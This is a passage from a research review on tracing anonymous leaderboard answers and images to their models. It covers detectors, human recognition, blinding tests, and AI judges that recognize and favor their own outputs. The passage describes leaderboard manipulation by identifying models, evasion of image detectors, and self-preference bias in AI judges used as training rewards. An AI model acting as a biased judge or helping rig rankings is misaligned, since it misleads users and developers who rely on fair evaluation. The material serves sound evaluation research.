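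Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, examined 143,209 runs by 117 models. They could match an agent's overall pattern of behavior across different software projects and programming languages, though they could not fully rule out differences in the mix of tasks. They also found that behavior changed with the harness and with how much reasoning the model did. Organizers of blind comparisons can at least run every model in the same harness, so that a familiar set of tools doesn't reveal which model is running. Anyone who can watch the models work would still see their own habits of searching, editing and testing.

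## How accurately anonymous answers and images can be traced to a model

Detectors can trace many anonymous answers and images to the model that made them. But researchers have tested detectors on quite different tasks, so comparing their accuracy figures takes some care.

### What a detector has to decide

In its simplest form, detection is a yes-or-no question about one target model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* sets it out formally. Call the target M, the prompt P and the answer R. The detector f reads the prompt and the answer and should return:

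f(P, R) = 1 if R is one of M's replies to P, and 0 if another model wrote it

The classifier makes a miss when it outputs 0 for an answer that the target model wrote, and a false alarm when it outputs 1 for an answer that the target model didn't write.

Other researchers show the detector two answers, one of which is always the target's, and ask it to choose the target's. Others ask it to name the model that wrote an answer, with or without a list to choose from. Guessing would be right half the time with two answers and one time in 22 with a list of 22 models, so 60% accuracy is poor on the first task but impressive on the second. None of these tasks quite matches an arena, where usually neither answer comes from the target.

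### A separate detector for each prompt

Someone who wants to find a particular model on Arena can choose the prompt, so they can send it to every model beforehand, collect the answers and train a detector for that prompt alone.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested whether answers could be traced to the model that wrote them, using 22 models that included versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The study took 200 prompts from each of eight categories: everyday chat in English, Chinese, Spanish, Indonesian and Persian, coding, mathematics, and requests for help with something harmful. Each model answered each prompt 50 times. For every combination of prompt and target model, the researchers mixed the target's 50 answers with 50 from other models, trained a detector on 80% of them and tested it on the rest.

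The detectors used very little of each answer. The most accurate version worked from a "bag of words", a count of how often each word appears, regardless of order. Logistic regression, the method Arena uses to calculate its ratings, then gives each word a weight and turns the weighted counts into a probability:

P(target wrote it) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …))

Here c₁, c₂, … are the counts, w₁, w₂, … are the weights, and b is a constant. A word that the target uses more often than the other models gets a positive weight, so each appearance raises the probability.

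On English chat prompts, detectors using counts of individual words identified whether an answer came from a given model with accuracy ranging from 92.0% for Alibaba's Qwen2 to 95.8% for GPT-4o mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Even detectors using only the total number of words in an answer were right 67% to 78% of the time. Accuracy fell only slightly when the other answers came from a larger pool of models.

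Accuracy was highest on the specialized prompts and on languages other than English. With the best prompts for each model, it passed 95%. The high accuracy on mathematics is a little surprising, since correct answers to a math problem should agree. For example, one prompt asks for the center of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9, which is (3, −1). But a model can set out the algebra in many ways, and it probably uses much the same one each time. Harmful requests may work for a similar reason, because models tend to refuse in stock phrases. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

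Collecting the answers cost at most $2.20 per prompt, so preparation is cheap. But a detector trained on the circle problem is no use for a question about a lease. These results show how well a prepared attacker can identify a model, but they are much weaker evidence of how well a voter could do so while asking ordinary questions.

A developer has easier ways to identify its own model's answers. Arena gets many of its answers through developers' paid services, so a developer could log everything its model writes and search the log for an anonymous answer. The developer could also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that only the developer knows how to check. Either method could work even if the model had no distinctive style.

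### One detector for every prompt

*InterPol* tested whether detectors could identify a model's answers to prompts they had not been trained on. Researchers at Yonsei University collected answers from 12 models to 1,400 prompts written by Arena users. They trained detectors on 1,000 of the prompts, used 200 to choose the best version, and tested on the remaining 200. In each test, the detector was given two answers to the same prompt, one from the target model and one from another model, and had to choose the target's.

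Word counts did much worse here, identifying GPT-4o's answers only 70.9% of the time, compared with over 90% for similar models in the earlier study. This is mainly because the earlier study trained and tested each detector on answers to a single prompt. Word counts mostly reflect an answer's subject, so keeping the subject constant left only the differences between models. A detector for every prompt has to distinguish the few words a model overuses on any subject from the thousands that depend on the subject.

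More examples make it easier to trace answers to a model. The word-counting program in Sun and colleagues' study did better, but it was trained on ten times as many answers from each model.

The Yonsei researchers replaced word counts with a language model and trained it on imitations of the target. Most answers by other models are easy to tell from the target's, so a detector soon stops learning from them. Imitations are harder to distinguish, and the researchers could control the difficulty.

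First they trained a small model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, to reproduce the target's answers. They then blended this copy with the original Phi-4-mini. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and two versions of the same model can be mixed by averaging them:

blended weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × copy's weights

The blend writes like Phi-4-mini when α is 0 and is the best available imitation of the target when α is 1, with partial imitations in between. The researchers confirmed that as α increased, the blend became better at predicting the target's real answers, and its own answers became more similar to them.

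The detector gives each answer a score. It trained on sets of three answers to the same prompt: the target's, an imitation, and the answer by another model that was closest in meaning to the target's. It had to score them in that order. For any two of the three, the training tried to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−(higher-ranked answer's score − lower-ranked answer's score)))

The loss is close to zero when the right answer scores far higher than the other, and it grows when the order is wrong. This is again the Bradley–Terry model, with an answer's resemblance to the target replacing a competitor's strength. The researchers trained the detector first on imitations with α = 0.5, then on closer ones with α = 0.75. Whenever it still scored another model's answer above the target's, they trained it on just those two answers, without the imitation.

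The table gives the share of pairs in which each detector chose correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Detector and test | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 70.9% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary neural classifier | 89.8% | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| *InterPol* | 90.8% | 100% | 94.6% |
| *InterPol*, without the prompt | 87.9% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| *InterPol*, against a model from the same family | 74.0% | 100% | 91.5% |
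| *InterPol*, against closely rated models | 94.9% | 80.6% | 98.9% |

For GPT-4o, an ordinary classifier built on a language model did nearly as well as the one trained on imitations. Training on imitations helped more on prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset, where the ordinary classifier scored 72.6% and the one trained on imitations scored 88.7%. On the Arena prompts, the full training method averaged 95.1% across the three targets, compared with 86.3% for a version trained only on pairs of real answers.

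Hiding the prompt from the detector made little difference to its accuracy, so it can't have been relying mainly on how well each answer fitted the question.

Models from the same family were sometimes much harder to tell apart. The detector chose correctly between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini only 74.0% of the time, compared with 69.0% using word counts. Google's Gemma 2 27B, a general-purpose language model given only a few labeled examples in its prompt, did better on this pair, at 87.0%. But the detector easily distinguished Gemini 2.5 Pro from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

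For the test with closely rated models, the researchers matched each target against the other two and five models whose Arena ratings in November 2025 ranged from 1,416 to 1,428. If models with similar ratings wrote similarly, all three targets should have become harder to identify, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro did. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 became easier. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was matched against Zhipu's GLM-4.6, the detector was right only 58.0% of the time, not far above guessing. So a model is harder to identify against a rival that writes similarly, but not necessarily against one with a similar rating.

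A public arena also keeps adding models that no detector has been trained on. When the researchers trained detectors on seven rivals and tested them on nine others, average accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 92.9% on the original seven. With GPT-5, a newer target, accuracy was 96.0%. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers varied how randomly Gemini chose its words.

The researchers deleted words from GPT-4o's answers to see which ones affected the detector's scores. They chose 20 cases that the detector got right and a word-counting method got wrong. Removing the ten words that mattered most to the detector reduced GPT-4o's lead over the other answer by 11.6 points on average, compared with 6.2 for ten random words. In an answer about virtual reality in healthcare, the important words included "improve", "treatment", "outcomes" and "education", which few readers would consider typical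 of ChatGPT.

### Asking a language model who wrote a text

All of these detectors need hundreds of labeled answers. Desai and colleagues found in November 2026 that the strongest language models can often identify the source of a text without any. They gave five models one text at a time from the collection they had used to study the companies' styles, and asked for the developer, family and exact version of the model that wrote it. The five models had no examples, list of candidates or web search.

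| Model acting as detector | Right company, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right company, for texts from eight other developers | Right model family, all texts | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
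| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from the three biggest developers. It did this even for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which were released later. Some of each company's style evidently carries over from one model version to the next, even though favorite phrases change.

Naming the exact model was much harder, and accuracy depended on how long the model had been public. Opus 5.5 correctly identified about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but none from the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 identified 64% of texts from the three older models, but only one of 1,792 from the newer ones. Both usually named an older model from the same company. Language models may learn how other models write from examples in their training data, which would explain this pattern because the data would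 contain few examples from new models. If so, each model will become easier to name after the next round of training, though it may no longer be at the top of the leaderboard by then.

Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 98% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but that figure doesn't show how often it was right when it named one of those companies. The overall scores imply that about 382 of every 1,000 texts came from the three companies, and Opus 5.5 attributed about 374 of them correctly. It got about 496 of the other 618 wrong. If every one of those mistakes named Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, only 43% of its answers naming one of the three would be right. The true figure may be close to this worst case, because the strongest detectors attributed most texts by several smaller developers' models to Claude or GPT.

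Text from smaller developers' models can be recognizable too. Fable 5.2 correctly identified Moonshot as the developer for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, sounded like Claude.

The texts in this study were complete pieces of prose written to a brief. An Arena answer may be two sentences long or consist mostly of code, so accuracy could well be lower there. But the method needs no programming or preparation, since a voter can simply paste an anonymous answer into a chatbot and ask which model wrote it.

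### Tracing images

People also vote on anonymous images. Most image leaderboards supply the prompt, so voters can't prepare one in advance, but two studies by overlapping teams found that this does little to keep the models anonymous. Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, tested 19 image generators on 280 prompts from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, extended the work to 22 generators from eight companies.

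Both studies start from the fact that a written prompt leaves many details unspecified. One of their example prompts asks for an impressionistic painting of a busy city street in the rain, with bright umbrellas, but doesn't mention the viewpoint, the range of colors or the thickness of the brushstrokes. Given this prompt several times, one generator tends to fill in these details in much the same way each time, while another fills them in differently.

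To identify an anonymous image, the researchers sent its prompt to every candidate model and collected several images from each. An image encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, turned each picture into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. The researchers averaged the lists for each model's k images to find the center of its cluster:

center = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k) / k

They encoded the anonymous image in the same way and chose the model whose center was nearest. The method requires no training.

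With 30 reference images per model, the method identified the right model for about 87% of images in the first study, where guessing would get 5%, and for 91% in the second. Even with one reference image per model, accuracy was 57% in the first study and 62% in the second. With five, accuracy in the second study was about 85%, at a cost of about $5.40 for each image identified. That is expensive for a casual voter but not for a company that wants to promote its model.

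Closely related image generators were also easy to tell apart. In the first study, the method confused two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 about 3% of the time and two versions of Flux 3.8% of the time. Text detectors were worse at telling GPT-4o from GPT-4o mini.

The second study also trained conventional classifiers on 44,000 images made from other prompts. The best one identified the model behind only 54.9% of the leaderboard's images. As with word counts, a detector does much better when it can compare outputs made from the same prompt.

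Some prompts make the model easier to identify than others. Naseh and colleagues scored each prompt by the share of models whose images formed a clearly separate cluster. Requests for oil paintings and anime portraits tended to score high, while landscapes, city streets and logos scored lower. When they limited the test to 30 prompts with a perfect score, they identified the model behind every image. Someone who could choose the prompt could therefore identify models even more easily.

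The first study concludes that the distinctive look that gives a model its competitive edge also makes the model identifiable. The researchers didn't ask anyone which images they preferred, so the link between the look and the competitive edge is an assumption, though a reasonable one. If it is right, a leaderboard can't remove the look without removing part of what people are voting on. Using only prompts for which the generators produce similar images would have the same drawback, because voters would have less to choose between.

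Naseh and colleagues instead made small changes to each image's pixels, moving it away from its own model's cluster and towards an image by another model. The detector's accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, 54% and 46% as they allowed larger changes, but those were easier to see. Even 46% is about ten times what guessing would achieve. Adding noise to the altered images or enlarging them didn't help restore the detector's accuracy. But the alterations are meant to fool an encoder while looking the same to a person, so a voter who knows Midjourney's style would still recognize it.

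### How often an alarm is right

In most of these tests, the target appeared far more often than it would on a public arena. It wrote half of the answers in both the prompt-by-prompt and paired tests. On a site that chose evenly among 200 models, each would appear in only 1% of battles.

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 battles on such a site, and the target model appears in 100 of them. The detector errs 5% of the time in each direction, the rate that *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* assumes in its vote simulations. It correctly flags 95 of the target's 100 battles, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are correct.

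The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is how often the target appears, t is the share of its appearances that the detector catches, and f is the false alarm rate. When p is small, the share of alarms that are correct depends mainly on f. For half of its alarms to be correct in this example, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%.

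The example favors the detector because it counts errors by battle. If the 5% error rate applies to each answer instead, the detector checks 20,000 answers, 19,900 of them from other models. It raises 995 false alarms, and fewer than 9% of its alarms are correct.

A follow-up question can reduce false alarms by letting the detector check two replies in each battle and raise an alarm only if it flags both. If its errors on the two replies were independent, it would catch 90 of the 100 battles with the target and raise about 25 false alarms, so 78% of its alarms would be right. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model that writes like the target once will probably do it again.

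The same arithmetic applies to the image studies. Both teams report about 99% accuracy at deciding whether one particular model made an image, which is equivalent to naming the right model 91% of the time. Take 2,200 images, 100 from each of 22 models. A method that names the right model 91% of the time misses about 9 of the target model's images and wrongly attributes about 9 others to it. That makes 18 errors in 2,200 decisions, or 99.2% accuracy, but about 9% of the images it attributes to the target still come from other models.

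An attacker who can't afford to query the other models does much worse. Naseh and colleagues also tested a detector that had reference images only from the target model and flagged any image close enough to them. At one setting it was 92.6% accurate, but if each of the 22 models produced an equal share of the images, a detector that never flagged anything would be 95.5% accurate. At that setting, the detector missed 35% of the target's images and flagged 6% of the other models' images, so only about a third of the images it flagged would be the target's.

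Recognizing a company is easier than recognizing one model, partly because a company with several models appears more often. If a company had 10 of the 200 models, at least one would appear in about 10% of battles. With the same 5% error rates, 68% of the detector's positive detections would be correct. A voter loyal to OpenAI could therefore be right more than half the time when they think they have spotted one of its models, if they recognize its style as well as this detector does.

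## Whether human evaluators recognize models and judge them differently

Detectors can identify many models, but it is less clear whether people can. The few tests in which people tried to name the model behind a text were small, and accuracy ranged from no better than guessing to very high.

### How well people tell models apart

According to Carnegie Mellon University, Sun and colleagues were right only 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to tell two models apart themselves. If they recognized the model in some cases and guessed in the rest, half of their guesses would be right by luck, so these scores would mean that they recognized the model 20% to 40% of the time. Their research on the differences between models should have helped them, and they had only two models to choose from, while an Arena voter has hundreds.

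Samuel Müller, a doctoral student at the University of Freiburg, did considerably better in a homemade guessing game, described in *Are LMARENA.ai Scores Skewed by Industry Insiders?* (Müller, 2025). The game used answers from GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the easy version, the player sees two answers from each model and has to pair the answers that came from the same model. Müller got 17 of 20 rounds right on the first attempt. In the hard version, the player sees one answer from each model and has to identify which model wrote it. Müller got 13 of 20 right. Guessing would get about 3.3 of 20 right in either version, because there are six ways to assign three answers to three models.

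A round counts as right only if all three answers are identified correctly, so Müller must have identified between 65% and 77% of the individual answers in the hard version. Luck can't plausibly explain that. But Müller was the only player, had just practiced on the easy version, and wrote the questions, most of which were short, such as whether to drink coffee after 1 p.m.

Some of the clues would work equally well on Arena. Grok often wrote "I'm here to help", GPT-4o mentioned when its knowledge was out of date, and Gemini sometimes gave code in JavaScript when the others used Python. Others were raw formatting codes, such as the three hash signs that mark a heading. Chat sites normally convert these codes before anyone sees them.

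Müller was most worried about employees of AI companies, because they know their own models well and helped shape them to their taste. If half of OpenAI's roughly 2,000 employees had voted once a day for a year, they would have cast more than a tenth of the 2.7 million votes Arena had at the time. Müller had no data on how often employees actually vote.

People with very little practice are bad at identifying the source of a text. In *M4GT-Bench* (2024), annotators studied five example texts and then decided which of four sources had written each new one. They averaged 21% accuracy, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best annotator reached 27%. The models were older than any of those above, so the result mainly shows that a handful of examples is not enough.

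Someone who uses a model every day can recognize it from a single clue. In Refactoring English's *Which Design Doc Did a Human Write?*, readers compared software design documents. One reader correctly named Claude Opus because the document estimated the hours needed for each stage, which they had often seen in Claude's work. Most readers who guessed wrong mistook the human's document for AI writing because it was long and detailed.

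### What experience teaches

Experience using language models makes a large difference in the easier task of telling AI writing from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust...*, asked annotators to label 300 nonfiction articles as human or AI. The majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one article, even though they received no training or feedback. They relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary but also noticed how formal, original and clear an article was.

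A broader group of readers did far worse in *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people. They could not reliably tell human writing from that of six language models. People who rated their own expertise higher were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35, so self-rated expertise statistically accounted for about 12% of the variation in accuracy. Participants made about two judgments each on average, so most can have judged only a few texts.

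Neither study had participants identify which model had written a text. But both suggest that averages over the general public will understate what heavy users can do, and heavy users seem especially likely to vote on a site like Arena. Arena also gives voters feedback that Russell and colleagues' annotators didn't have. It reveals both models' names after each battle, so a regular voter gets two labeled examples every time. Nobody appears to have measured whether regular voters become better at naming models, although Arena could find out by asking them.

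### Guessing who made a code-named model

Companies often release new models under false names, and users enjoy working out who made them. Many of these models appear on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies.

The guesses can be badly wrong. On March 11, 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared there without a named developer. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4 is revealed to be from Xiaomi* reports that people took it for the Chinese company DeepSeek's next big model. A week later, Xiaomi said it was an early test version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro (RTHK, 2026). The two companies' models may have had something in common, because a former DeepSeek researcher, Luo Fuli, runs the Xiaomi team. But people were also eagerly awaiting DeepSeek V4, which made it easy to mistake an impressive, unnamed model for it.

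In August 2026, another model, Ox Alpha, prompted conflicting guesses about who made it. GeekPark's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), a Chinese article about anonymous releases, says the most popular theory linked it to Zhipu's GLM models. Users pointed to its tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces), its error messages and some of its writing habits. Two days later, Syzov's *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha* (2026), a Ukrainian report, said that confidence in this theory had faded. Some people now suspected Microsoft, and two Reddit posts contradicted each other about whether the model was Chinese.

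These conditions favored recognition because users could test the models for days, compare notes and examine technical traces that Arena voters never see. But the models were new, so nobody had used them under their real names. A model that has been public for months should be easier to recognize. News coverage also favors the most puzzling cases, so we can't use these episodes to estimate how often users guess right.

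A model can do well without a recognized name. Alibaba's video generator HappyHorse appeared anonymously on an Artificial Analysis leaderboard and reached first place, ahead of well-known models from ByteDance and Kuaishou. Alibaba confirmed that it had made the model only after several days of discussion. This result doesn't show whether the familiar rivals gained or lost votes from being recognized. GeekPark suggests that the mystery is itself good marketing, because developers who might ignore a lesser-known company's new model will try one with a strange name and no named owner.

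### Clues in work that experts graded

Expert graders have more time to notice clues than someone casting a quick vote. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experienced professionals compare files made by AI models with files made by human experts. The 220 tasks came from 44 occupations, and one comparison took over an hour on average. The graders saw no labels, and the researchers had removed model names from the filenames.

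The researchers did not change the style or content of the files, and they acknowledge in a footnote that graders may have been able to infer which model made them. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok, which a search for the name could have caught. They do not report in the footnote how many graders noticed.

More than half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced contained black squares where something had failed to display. A grader who had seen a few of these could conclude that they came from the same model, even without knowing its name. The squares were also a real defect, so graders were right to count them against GPT-5. When the researchers told the model to check its files more carefully, the squares disappeared and graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The instructions fixed other faults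 too, so the gain doesn't show whether removing this clue to the model's identity affected the votes.

Graders in this kind of test can also be biased without being able to tell one model from another. A lawyer who distrusts AI could be biased just by noticing that a machine wrote one of two contracts, and Russell and colleagues' results suggest that some professionals could notice this easily. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Distrust of AI would lower that figure, and enthusiasm would raise it. The bias would distort the ranking of the models less if it applied to all of them equally, but it would affect a model that sounded more human less than the others.

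Graders showed no obvious loyalty to the sponsor, since Anthropic's model came first in a study by OpenAI. They favored Claude's work mainly for its appearance and GPT-5's for its accuracy, both of which are reasonable grounds for a preference.

### Whether a name changes the verdict

There is little direct evidence that a model's name changes people's verdicts. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) compared the scores AI judges gave to answers with no labels, true labels and swapped labels, such as Gemini's answers labeled as Claude's. Researchers could use the same design with human voters. The closest experiments with people have tested the effects of other beliefs about a model, such as how capable or politically neutral it is.

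*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) let people in Britain choose between two chatbots, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both were secretly GPT-4o mini, and both had the same invented brand name, "GREGALE", to keep attitudes to real companies from affecting the results. Among people who were also told that the three-star model used less energy, 39% chose it, compared with fewer than 5% of those who saw only the stars.

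Among the 173 people who saw the energy information, those who chose the five-star model had a median satisfaction score of 6.00, compared with 5.33 for those who chose the three-star model. Their median rating of the model's quality was also higher, at 5.33 compared with 5.00. The reported effect sizes were 0.26 for satisfaction and 0.27 for quality. Those effect sizes mean that if you picked one person at random from each group, the five-star user would give the higher score about 63% of the time, counting a tie as half.

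This fits the idea that people rate an answer more highly when they expect a good model to have written it, but the participants chose their own model. Those who gave up two stars to save energy may have been harder to please in general, or may have felt they had made a sacrifice. Assigning the star ratings at random would have removed this problem. The difference may also be larger than a brand name would produce, since stars are an explicit rating of quality.

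*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a randomized American experiment in which 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had portrayed it as politically biased, so people's beliefs about a named model can change how they respond to it. However, the experiment measured persuasion, not which of two answers people preferred. People who distrust a chatbot may also argue with it more and get different replies.

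After GPT-5 launched, many ChatGPT users were still attached to the older GPT-4o, and an anonymous programmer built a site where they could choose between unlabeled answers from the two models. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that the results users posted were split, much like the public argument. Separately, Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings, had paid evaluators compare the two as "Model A" and "Model B", and they slightly preferred GPT-4o. Surge AI described GPT-4o as a flattering friend and GPT-5 as a polite professional. Loyalty to the older model's name is therefore unlikely to fully explain users' attachment to it, because the two models still differed in manner when their names were hidden.

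First AI Movers quotes the blind test's creator as saying that both models had instructions to give short answers without formatting "because otherwise it's too easy to see which one is which." This made the test fairer but also removed part of what users like or dislike in ordinary use.

Arena has votes from visitors who picked two models by name as well as votes from blind battles. Comparing the two sets might seem to settle the matter, but people who choose Claude and Gemini by name probably have different questions and tastes from people who accept whatever the site gives them. It would be better to reveal the names before the vote in a random sample of ordinary battles, and keep those votes out of the ranking. Such an experiment needn't be large. For two evenly matched models, the number of votes needed in each group is roughly:

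n = 3.92 / d²

Here d is the change in win rate that the experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. For a change of 3 percentage points (d = 0.03), each group needs about 4,400 votes.

An effect found this way would have to be scaled down for blind battles, where only voters who recognize a model can act on its identity. Suppose revealing the names moves model A's win rate from 50% to 55%, and a fifth of voters would have recognized the models anyway. If those voters react to recognizing a model as others react to seeing its name, blind battles already contain a fifth of the effect, or 1 percentage point. That equals about 7 rating points, which was the gap between first and second place on Arena in November 2026.

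### Testing the blinding

To estimate how many voters recognize a model, an organizer can copy the drug trials that ask patients to guess their treatment. The statistician Heejung Bang and two colleagues published a simple way to score such guesses in 2004, now known as Bang's blinding index:

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone asked

The index is the number of people who are right minus the number who are wrong, divided by the total, which includes people who answer "unsure". If 100 people read answers by Claude and guess whether Claude or Gemini wrote them, and 60 are right, 20 are wrong and 20 are unsure, the index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40. Random guessing gives an index near 0, and perfect recognition gives 1. A negative index means more people are wrong than right, perhaps because Claude now writes the way they expect Gemini to.

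With only 100 people, the result is imprecise. The standard error is the square root of (0.60 + 0.20 − 0.40²) / 100, or 0.08, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.56. The whole interval is well above 0, so the blinding has failed for many of these readers.

The organizer should calculate the index separately for each model. If everyone always guesses Claude, the index is 1 for Claude's answers and −1 for Gemini's, which shows that people have a favorite guess and can't tell the models apart. Averaging the two would give 0 and hide this pattern.

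The formula assumes two possible answers, as in a trial with a drug and a placebo. With 50 models to choose from, random guesses would be wrong 98% of the time, and the index would be −0.96 even though nobody had been misled. One solution is to ask only "Is this Claude or Gemini?" Another is to borrow a correction from multiple-choice exams and divide the wrong guesses by the number of wrong options:

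adjusted index = (right − wrong / (k − 1)) / everyone asked

Here k is the number of options, and with two options the formula is the same as Bang's. We can use it to roughly compare the earlier tests if we assume that nobody answered "unsure".

| Who guessed | Options | Correct | Adjusted index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 2 | 60% to 70% | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Müller, hard version | 3 | 65% to 77% | 0.48 to 0.65 |
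| *M4GT-Bench* annotators | 4 | 21% | −0.05 |

None of these people were voting on answers to their own questions, so the table is a guide to what practice can achieve, not an estimate for Arena.

A good answer can itself prompt the right guess, so a high index does not prove that voters recognized a model's style. The annotators for *M4GT-Bench* tried to tell OpenAI's models apart by quality, assuming that GPT-4 wrote better than ChatGPT, which in turn wrote better than the older davinci-003. Suppose voters know that one of two answers comes from a famous model, and always guess that it wrote the better one. If the famous model gives the better answer 70% of the time, they will be right 70% of the time and score 0.40 without recognizing either model's style.

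Drug trials can reduce this problem by asking patients to guess their treatment before the drug has had time to work. The organizer of an AI comparison could show voters only the first sentence or two of each answer and ask them to guess the models before they can tell which answer is better. This will miss people who recognize a model by its closing offer of help or the layout of the whole answer, so the measured recognition rate is likely to be too low.

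The organizer could instead use pairs of answers that independent experts have rated equally good. Voters in the example above could then no longer identify the famous model by picking the better answer, so the index would fall from 0.40 to about 0. If it stayed near 0.40, voters would have to be using something other than quality. Easy factual questions are a convenient source of such pairs because most models answer them correctly, though a model may be harder to recognize in a short answer than in a long one.

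To check whether asking voters to guess the models changes their votes, an organizer can ask only a random half of them and compare how the two halves vote.

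## Whether AI judges recognize and favor their own writing

An AI judge that is also one of the competing models needs no practice to learn that model's style, because the same network produced it. Hiding the models' names may therefore do less to blind an AI judge than a person. Human voters' loyalties to different models can also partly cancel out, but a single AI judge often scores every answer, so no other judge offsets its bias.

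Developers use AI judges in training as well as on leaderboards. If a judge favors its own style and its scores serve as the reward, the model being trained will drift toward that style whether or not its answers improve. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) warn of this loop in cases where a model trains on its own verdicts.

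### Early tests of self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether AI judges favor their own text because they recognize it. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human-written summaries.

In the pairwise test, the researchers showed a model two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and asked it to identify the one it had written or, in a separate run, to pick the better one. The models often chose by position. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4 chose a different summary as the better one 25% of the time, and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time. To account for this, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the model's confidence. In the individual test,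 they showed the model one summary and asked it either to judge whether it had written the summary or to rate the summary from one to five.

GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models. When shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and it very rarely identified a summary as its own.

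The pairwise test also showed self-preference. For each pair of models, the shares of support that the two gave their own summaries added up to more than 100%. Without bias, they should add up to exactly 100%, so if GPT-4 gives its own summaries 70% against GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 should give its own 30%.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further to recognize their own summaries. With pairs drawn from 500 articles, both models passed 90% accuracy. Across the fine-tuned versions, the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear.

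To rule out side effects of training, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels, or always answering "1". These versions fell on the same line relating recognition to preference. The researchers treat this as evidence that the two are linked, but some of the pattern is automatic. A model that always answers "1" will score exactly 50% on both tests once the two orders are averaged, whether or not it can recognize its own writing. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices generally, which could push both scores away from 50% together.

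### Three explanations

A judge may favor its own answers because it recognizes them, as Panickssery and colleagues proposed. This would be identity bias.

It may also just like text that it finds easy to predict. A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, and researchers summarize these probabilities as perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the judge gave to the N tokens of the answer. A probability of one half for every token gives a perplexity of 2, and one quarter gives 4. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model because it wrote them by choosing tokens to which it gave high probability. A judge that favors low-perplexity text would therefore favor its own answers for their style, without identifying who wrote them.

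A judge may favor its own answers because they are better. A strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's is usually right.

The remedies differ too. Hiding who wrote an answer would help against recognition, but against familiarity only if it changed the text itself.

### Using questions with known answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested judges from seven model families on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where a program or an answer key can check the answers. Stronger models favored their own answers more, mostly because those answers were correct. But stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

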